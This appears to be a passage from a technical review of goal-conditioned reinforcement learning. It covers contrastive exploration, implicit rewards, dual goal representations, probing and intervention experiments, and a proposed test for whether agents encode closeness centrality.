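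The tasks were to use a simulated robot arm to put a block in a bin, a lid on a box and a peg in a hole, and to navigate a spiral maze. Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes, or the maze in 400,000. The single-goal agents first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 episodes for the box, 9,300 for the bin, 11,700 for the maze and 15,900 for the peg. They also did better than agents that practiced on human-designed goals ranging from easy to hard.

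The arm learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up before its first success. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. As agents began to succeed reliably, they moved the object to fewer new positions. They had no reward for exploring and no schedule for when to stop exploring.

In one ablation, Liu and colleagues trained the policy only on the difficult goal. Performance got worse, so the agents weren't succeeding just by specializing in that goal. In another, they replaced the inner product between two encoders with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, and exploration became much less effective. This suggested that the representations were driving exploration, but Liu and colleagues could not explain how. They also plotted the lengths of the goal vectors across the robot's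 workspace, which is evidence on what the encoders represent.

### The implicit reward

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training makes the vector for a state and action equal to the average vector of the states that follow. Substituting this into the critic gives

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\big]$$

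The right-hand side is the discounted sum of a reward that, in each state, equals the inner product of that state's vector with the goal's. An agent that maximizes the critic's score therefore favors states that resemble the goal in its own representation, even if the critic contains no information about how to reach the goal. Under some idealized conditions, the assumption holds exactly for runs that share no states. It also holds approximately, up to a positive factor, if the vectors are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

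Before training, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state's vector resembles the goal's. The contrastive loss has to distinguish the states the agent has visited, and a component they all share doesn't help, so training strengthens the components that differ. Because every vector has length 1, the shared component has to shrink, and the visited states' vectors stop resembling the goal's. The agent then prefers unvisited states. Once it reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the way there. Their vectors move towards the goal's, and the agent follows the same route again.

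Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the shared component shrinks to zero, but only if the goal's vector is fixed and the other vectors start out symmetrically around it. They observe in experiments that the successful route stays attractive, but they do not prove it.

A test of whether the effect requires neural networks used a table that gave each state of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle its own 16-number vector. The agent could look up the result of each move. Before it solved the puzzle, the states it visited most often had vectors least similar to the goal's, and afterwards this pattern reversed. When the vectors were replaced with a separate number for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to reach the goal and still succeeded only rarely. The effect therefore seems to come from describing many states with short vectors, so that what the agent learns about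 one state affects others.

They also changed the representation to see whether the agent's behavior would change. In a maze with four large rooms, unrelated to the map of A to D, they gave a patch of states the same vector as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and often detoured through it even when the agent went on to reach the real goal. In another test they gave one room the opposite vector. The agent avoided that room during both training and testing and found other ways to the goal.

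These interventions show that behavior depends on an internal quantity, not just that a probe can decode one. But that quantity is resemblance to the goal rather than closeness or empowerment.

### Whether the implicit reward depends on the goal

The reward ψ(s)ᵀψ(g) contains the goal, so in general it changes with the command. Part of it may nevertheless be the same for all goals. If we write the goal's vector as the average goal vector ψ̄ plus a deviation, the reward becomes

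$$\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g) = \psi(s)^{\top}\bar\psi + \psi(s)^{\top}\big(\psi(g)-\bar\psi\big)$$

The first part does not depend on the goal. Early in training, when all the vectors are similar, it makes up nearly all of the reward. As visited states lose the component they share with other states, they should become less attractive for every goal the agent has not yet reached. The agent would then prefer unfamiliar states across many goals. Bastankhah and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it seems to follow from their account. Such a preference would favor central states only while they were unfamiliar, which probably wouldn't be long because an agent tends to pass through them often.

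The preference would also be temporary. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a table-based agent an imaginary goal that matched no state, it explored the whole maze, then wandered at random because no state resembled the goal any longer. In an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, a neural network agent given an impossible goal in a maze instead seemed to head for the goal, got stuck, and left many states unexplored. Its representation may have been less symmetrical, or the network may have generalized from visited states to unvisited ones.

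Other results indicate that much of the reward depends on the goal. In the imaginary-goal maze, two small patches were initialized to have no resemblance to the goal. The single-goal agent avoided them, while an agent that received a new random goal vector in each episode did not. An unfamiliar patch was therefore not attractive in itself. The agent with random goals also often got trapped in small regions. Getting trapped in the same regions whatever the goal would suggest a shared preference, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

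A comparison with a standard novelty bonus, which rewards the agent for unfamiliar observations whatever its goal, gives similar evidence. In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent explored 90% and the agent with the bonus explored 82%. When Bastankhah and colleagues added a dimension that the agent could move along freely but did not need, the figures were 40% and 65% of the enlarged maze. When they instead made one room produce random noise, the figures were 36% and 91%. This is weaker evidence that exploration depends on the goal, because a contrastive representation would probably not encode unpredictable noise under any command.

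The most direct comparison comes from an agent given two goals at once in the same room. It followed a weighted average of their vectors and often visited both in one episode. When its only goal was the one on the right, it always took a path that avoided the one on the left. It therefore visited the left-hand goal because it was commanded to, not because that place was on its way or generally attractive.

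### Separating a shared preference from shared routes

Researchers could use the same logic to test whether an agent prefers central states. Suppose two waypoints, X and Y, are on equally short routes from a starting room to several goals, but X has extra doors to rooms that are useless for those goals. An agent that favors well-connected rooms should choose X for every goal, while an agent that only takes short routes has no reason to prefer it. Researchers could then lengthen the route through X one step at a time until the agent stops choosing it. If the longest detour it accepts is similar for every goal, that would suggest a single goal-independent term.

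To control the comparison, the training data should include X and Y equally often, and half of the agents should train with the extra doors at Y instead of X. The extra doors give an agent more ways to leave the shortest route, so a critic that learns behavioral distances may score X lower even if the shortest routes from X and Y are the same length. Researchers should therefore measure how long the trained agent takes to reach each goal from X and from Y, and compare its choices with those times.

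*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players, to summarize agents' preferences among goals they never trained on. It finds that these preferences are roughly coherent, although nothing in training required this. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goals, and changing the order of the training stages could change their preferences considerably. Elo scores could also rank waypoints from an agent's choices under some goals, to test whether the ranking predicts its choices under others.

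A consistent ranking would still not show where the preference comes from. To find the source, researchers could average the critic's advantages over goals to estimate w(s, a), calculate what the average should be from the true distances, and subtract only the excess from the critic. If an agent that picks actions directly from the corrected critic no longer favors X, the preference came from a goal-independent term in the critic. The policy network would be the more likely source if the trained policy favored X but the original critic never did. No published study seems to have run this test on a goal-conditioned agent.

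## What probing and visualization have found

Besides testing an agent's choices, as described at the end of the last section, researchers can examine the trained network directly. They can plot its vectors or train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from them. None of the papers discussed here reports probing a goal-conditioned agent for centrality, bottlenecks or empowerment, or intervening on what such a probe found. The closest evidence is one map of vector lengths and a larger body of work on distances.

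### The length of a goal's vector

Most plots of these networks, such as QRL's value maps for MountainCar, show distances to one goal at a time. In an appendix to their single-goal experiments, Liu and colleagues instead plotted the squared length of each goal's vector, ‖ψ(g)‖², which doesn't depend on where the agent is. They used a task where a robot arm moves a block between bins, and took the goal encoder from early in training, before the arm had ever succeeded. They sampled positions uniformly and built a goal for each one, with the gripper and the block both there. The squared length was high at the walls and bottom of the bins, which nothing can pass through.

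Liu and colleagues looked at lengths because the average length over the positions the agent visited closely followed the training loss. They suggest that strong representations of features such as walls help the agent develop skills and recover from disturbances. They report no experiment that tests this hypothesis by changing the lengths.

The map gives each state a single value, as a goal-independent property would, but that value is the length of ψ(g), which represents the state as a goal rather than as a place to pass through. With an inner-product critic, doubling ψ(g) doubles every action's score for that goal, so the best action stays the same. At most, the policy would act less randomly when pursuing that goal, because its training also rewards some randomness and larger scores outweigh that reward.

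The loss does not fix the lengths either. For any invertible matrix M,

$$(M\phi)^{\top}(M^{-\top}\psi) = \phi^{\top}\psi$$

so many pairs of encoders give exactly the same scores. Suppose two goals have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 3), with squared lengths of 4 and 9. If we double the first coordinate of every goal vector and halve the first coordinate of every φ(s, a), no score changes, but the squared lengths become 16 and 9. The ranking of the two goals has reversed. Training may still settle on similar lengths each time, but a plot from one checkpoint cannot show that.

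It is also unclear why the walls stand out. Long vectors may mark places that are hard to reach, much as c(g) in Contrastive Metric Distillation is highest for the room that is hardest for the random walker to reach. A long vector would then indicate the opposite of a hub. But a block cannot be inside a wall, so the encoder had probably never seen those goals, and the high values could be an artifact of extrapolation. Vectors could also be long for goals that are rare in the data, although this explains the bottom of the bin less well, since the block normally rests there. Separating these explanations would require at least comparing vector length with visit frequency and with the results from an untrained encoder.

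### Goals described by their distances

It is easier to know what a representation contains when researchers build it from distances. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its optimal distances from all other states:

$$\varphi^{\vee}(g) = \big(d^*(s_1,g),\; d^*(s_2,g),\; \dots,\; d^*(s_n,g)\big)$$

In the four rooms, this is a column of the table. Room A becomes (0, 1, 2, 1) and room D becomes (3, 2, 1, 0). The paper defines distance using the optimal discounted value of arriving. This makes it the successor distance measured in steps, so the definition also works in environments with randomness.

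An agent given its goal's exact dual vector can compute the goal's incoming closeness with a single weighted sum, because incoming closeness is the average of a column.

Park and colleagues prove two properties of the dual vector. First, a policy given only the current state and the goal's dual vector can be optimal for every start and goal. The vector is enough because it identifies the goal, since no other state is at distance 0 from the goal. Second, the vector leaves out irrelevant detail. If two camera images show the same situation against different backgrounds, their dual vectors are identical, provided that each image could come from only one underlying situation.

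In practice, the full list of distances is too long to use, and the distances are unknown. Park and colleagues therefore train a value function of the form ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) to approximate the optimal distance, and keep φ(g) as the description of the goal. A separate agent then learns to act using φ(g) instead of the raw goal.

The method was tested on 20 OGBench tasks. On the 13 with numerical states, with GCIVL as the separate agent, average success was 41%, compared with 34% for raw goals and 35% for the best of four other learned representations. The largest gains were in manipulation, where success rose from 35% to 60% with two cubes and from 46% to 72% in a scene with several objects. Raw goals did better when a four-legged robot had to dribble a ball, succeeding 47% of the time, compared with 31% for the method.

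On the seven tasks with images, dual vectors matched or beat the alternatives on five and never succeeded on the other two, which were button puzzles. Raw goals solved those puzzles 22% and 65% of the time. The network's layout seems to be the cause, because raw goals also dropped to zero when the network processed the state and goal images separately, as the dual-vector method requires. The unweighted average success rate over the seven tasks was 30% for dual vectors and 38% for raw goals, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement across all 20 tasks is too strong.

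Park and colleagues also tried exact distances in Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing a button switches the lights around it. They described each board by its distances from 64 random boards, and agents given these descriptions learned much faster than agents given the original boards. But they replaced both the goal and the current state with these descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show which replacement helped.

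### Why a distance probe cannot fail in a maze

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* tests the two replacements separately, in mazes where a standard search algorithm gives the exact distance between any two cells. Probing turned out to be an uninformative way to measure how much a representation reveals about distance. In the large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, a multilayer probe for temporal distance scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it was given the goal's two raw coordinates, a fixed random projection or a learned representation. A simpler probe scored higher on a random 256-number projection than on the raw goal.

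The scores are so high because a goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else. Any representation that preserves the position contains the information needed to predict those distances, and a flexible probe can learn the layout of the maze from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang described this problem in 2019 for probes of language models, where a strong enough probe can learn to compute a quantity that the network never computed. Their remedy, called a control task, is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels and see how much worse it does.

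A probe for closeness would have the same problem, because closeness is also a function of position. In any fixed maze, a flexible probe could compute it from the coordinates.

The researchers instead used min-plus decoding, which involves no training. The goal's vector φ(g) lists its distances from a set of landmarks, and the decoded distance is the shortest route through any one of them:

$$\hat d(s,g) = \min_i\,\big[\,d(s,a_i) + \varphi_i(g)\,\big]$$

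where a_i is the i-th landmark. Suppose the landmarks in the four rooms are B and D, the goal is D and the agent is in A. The goal's vector is (2, 0), and A is 1 step from B and 3 steps from D. The decoded distance is the smaller of 1 + 2 and 3 + 0, which is 3, the correct value. The paper writes the first distance in the opposite direction, from the landmark to s. This makes no difference in its mazes, where every corridor is two-way, but in the four rooms it would give a distance of 1.

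Min-plus decoding never gives too short a distance when the vector is exact, because of the triangle inequality. When every cell was a landmark, the decoded distances matched the true ones to within rounding error. The researchers could then measure quality as the rank correlation between decoded and true distances. But the method only works if the vector's entries are meant to be distances from known landmarks, so it can assess a damaged table of distances but not the vectors of an ordinary contrastive encoder, whose coordinates have no such meaning. For those vectors, the natural readout without training is the critic's own score.

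### Damaging the distances without changing behavior

The next experiment varied only the quality of the agents' goal vectors. One version added noise only to the longest quarter of the distances. At the highest noise level, the rank correlation stayed at 0.997 for nearby goals but fell from 1.00 to −0.41 for distant ones, partly reversing their order. Success fell by 6.4 percentage points for GCIVL and 5.1 for contrastive learning, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

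The researchers also replaced the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each cell of the maze. These are the success rates of GCIVL in the large maze.

| What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw goal | 15.7% |
| Learned dual vector for the goal | 32.2% |
| Exact distances for the goal | 30.0% |
| Random numbers for the goal | 31.9% |
| Exact distances for the agent's own position | 64.7% |
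| Random numbers for the agent's own position | 71.5% |

The random numbers contain no information about distance, but they worked as well as the exact distances for representing goals. These agents therefore seem to use the goal's vector for little more than identifying the goal's cell, which is all the sufficiency theorem requires. In this maze, learned dual vectors and random numbers both doubled the success rate achieved with raw goals. A raw goal includes the robot's joint angles, which the random numbers leave out and the learned vectors can largely ignore. Discarding the joint angles may have helped the learned vectors more than adding distances did.

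The researchers do not claim that the quality of the distances has no effect. Contrastive agents in a medium point maze improved from 37.8% to 57.4% when exact distances replaced the learned vector, and many of the confidence intervals extend about ten points in each direction. The study also tested exact distances only in mazes, while dual vectors helped most with cubes and other objects.

How the network processes the goal also matters. In one variant of GCIVL, the policy and value networks used attention, which lets a network weigh parts of its input differently depending on the situation. Success was 63.2% with exact distances and 36.1% with the learned vector. An agent can apparently benefit from better distances if its network is suited to using them.

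In two training runs, the policy attended mostly to the area around the goal. The landmark nearest the goal, which is the same wherever the agent starts, received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much attention weight as chance would predict. The landmark on the min-plus route received 1.59 and 1.43 times the chance amount, which would look like evidence of route planning without that comparison.

The effects were much larger when the researchers attached the same codes to the agent's own position. Contrastive agents that already had exact goal distances improved from 80.8% to 89.9% success when they also received exact distances for their current cell. Switching from learned to exact distances for the goal had lowered their success by 1.4 points. The code probably helps by making it easier for the network to tell cells apart, rather than by showing the agent where it is on the map of travel times.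 For GCIVL, random numbers did at least as well as exact distances, and heavily damaged distances did 19.8 points better.

Sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates, which require no map, raised GCIVL from 32.2% to 83.9%. The researchers leave open exactly why this works. The longest wavelength tested, about eight cells, worked best, so the gain cannot come only from making neighboring cells look as different as possible.

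The paper does not discuss what these experiments imply about closeness. In a two-way maze, a cell's average distance from the landmarks measures both its incoming and its outgoing closeness, so agents with the exact state code could have computed their own closeness with one weighted sum. They did no better than agents with random numbers, which means that easy access to closeness gave them no visible advantage. Success rates do not reveal whether it changed which of two equally short routes they took.

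### Waypoints on a map

A different kind of picture comes from Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*. Their method, C-Slerp, infers intermediate waypoints directly from a contrastive encoder. Every vector has length 1, so each state is a point on a sphere. The score for one state following another is ψ(s)ᵀRψ(s⁺), where R is a learned rotation that allows the two directions to have different scores. To find K waypoints, the method

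1. applies the rotation K + 1 times to the goal's vector,
2. places K points at equal intervals along the arc from the current state's vector to the rotated goal, and
3. rotates each point back by the appropriate amount.

It then gives the policy one of these points to aim for. K comes from comparing the state's vector with the goal's vector after different numbers of rotations.

Park and colleagues located the waypoints by encoding every position on a grid with 0.2-meter spacing and finding the position whose vector was closest to each waypoint. On the resulting maps, the waypoints lie at intermediate positions along the path to the goal. The number of waypoints generally fell as the agent got closer to the goal. In one humanoid maze, it rose again after the robot arrived, because the robot fell over and its torso was no longer at the target height. The number therefore depends on the robot's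 posture as well as its location.

This method trains no probe, so it avoids the control-task problem. But a nearest-neighbor search always returns some position, even if the waypoint's vector is unlike that of any real state. The maps are also individual examples and don't measure how often waypoints lie on a shortest route. There is better evidence that the geometry matters for behavior. When Park and colleagues fixed R so that both directions had the same score, the agents failed to learn the tasks they were given.

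Each waypoint depends on both the start and the goal, so a single map does not measure centrality. Counting how often each position appears as a waypoint across many starts and goals would give a learned version of betweenness, but a high count would not by itself show that the agent prefers that position.

A map of vector lengths like the one for the robot bins would be uniform here, since all the lengths are 1. The critic's average score over goals might also be uniform. C-Slerp's derivation assumes that the vectors of typical future states are spread evenly over the sphere. If so, their average ψ̄ is zero, and the average score φ(s, a)ᵀψ̄ is zero for every state and action. This assumption is probably only roughly true in a maze with central and remote places. The length of ψ̄ in a trained agent would show how large the goal-independent average could be.

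### From a probe to a change in behavior

The most complete example of a probe followed by an intervention involves an agent that receives no commanded goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. Planning ahead helps because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each layer of the agent's network stores a vector of 32 numbers for every square.

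Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes could also predict "never". The smallest probes had 160 parameters and received the vector for only one square, so they could not compute a route themselves. They did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw observation. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over those steps.

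They then used the probes to change the agent's plans. A linear probe has a vector for each answer, and adding that vector to a square's vector pushes the network towards representing that answer. They built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. In each level, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for an arrow towards the long one. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

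| Layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked as well, though their success varied widely between sets. Disturbing the network is sometimes enough to produce a detour, so Bush and colleagues needed the control to show that the content of the plan mattered. The intervention is good evidence that this agent acts on its plans, but it doesn't show that the agent values open or well-connected positions, because each plan is specific to the level.

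Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used more controls for the probes but fewer for the intervention. The study probed world models, networks that predict the next frames of the video games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the ball's horizontal position from one of them with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same probe scored below zero on raw pixels, on an untrained network and with shuffled labels, so training had made the ball's position easier to read. For the paddle, the world model scored 0.9994 but raw pixels scored 0.9989, so the near-perfect score was not evidence that the network had learned anything about the paddle.

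Zhang then pushed the network's internal vectors along the probe directions and found that larger pushes changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because pushing a network further in almost any direction will probably change its output more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

### An adequate test for centrality

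Methods exist for testing whether a goal-conditioned agent encodes closeness centrality, but the test needs several controls at once. A good environment would be small enough to calculate every distance exactly and would have some one-way doors, so that outgoing closeness, incoming closeness and empowerment rank states differently.

Researchers should first average the critic's scores or distances over the same goals for every state, which requires no training. They can then train a linear probe on the encoder's vectors, in case the network represents closeness in a way that this average misses. They should run the same probe on an untrained encoder with the same architecture. They should also train the probe to predict an arbitrary number for each cell, because a linear probe with 256 inputs can usually fit any labels for 256 cells. For the same reason, only the probe's accuracy on new cells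 is informative.

Researchers need a stronger control to rule out that the probe predicts closeness from coordinates alone. They could train one agent on many mazes, with the layout as part of its observation, and test the probe on mazes that neither the agent nor the probe has seen. The same coordinates would be central in one maze and remote in another, so they could not predict closeness by themselves. The probe would still have to outperform one trained on the untrained encoder's output, because the layout that both encoders receive determines closeness.

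Visit frequency is probably the hardest alternative to rule out, since agents often pass through central places. In the four rooms, the random walker's visits correlate with a room's mean optimal distance at −0.89 for distances into the room and −0.45 for distances out of it. A probe that had found only visit frequency would therefore seem to have found incoming closeness. Researchers could separate the two by collecting two datasets with very different visit frequencies from the same maze and training an agent on each. If the method is designed to learn the optimal distance, the readout should be the same for both agents. A contrastive critic's readout should change, but only as much as the behavioral distances in the two datasets predict.

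If closeness passes these controls, the next step is an intervention, and the obvious version would do nothing. Adding the same vector to φ(s, a) for every action in a state changes all the scores for a given goal by the same amount, which cancels. The edit has to change the differences between actions. One way is to remove part of each vector's component along the probe's direction v:

$$\phi'(s,a) = \phi(s,a) - \alpha\,\big(v^{\top}\phi(s,a)\big)\,v$$

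where v has length 1 and α controls how much to remove. Researchers should then choose actions directly from the edited critic. The usual policy network takes raw states and goals, so editing the critic's vectors has no effect on it until it trains again. Testing the policy itself would require a probe and an edit in its own hidden layers.

Researchers should give the edited agent the choice between waypoints X and Y from the previous section, where X is better connected. For comparison, they should remove directions that encode coordinates or visit frequency, and random directions along which the actions differ as much.

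Removing the whole component could create a preference for Y, because even a perfect critic scores central rooms higher on average and relies on goal-specific terms to compensate. Increasing α gradually from zero is a better test. If the agent initially favors X and that preference disappears at about the same α for every goal, that would be good evidence that a shared closeness signal caused it.
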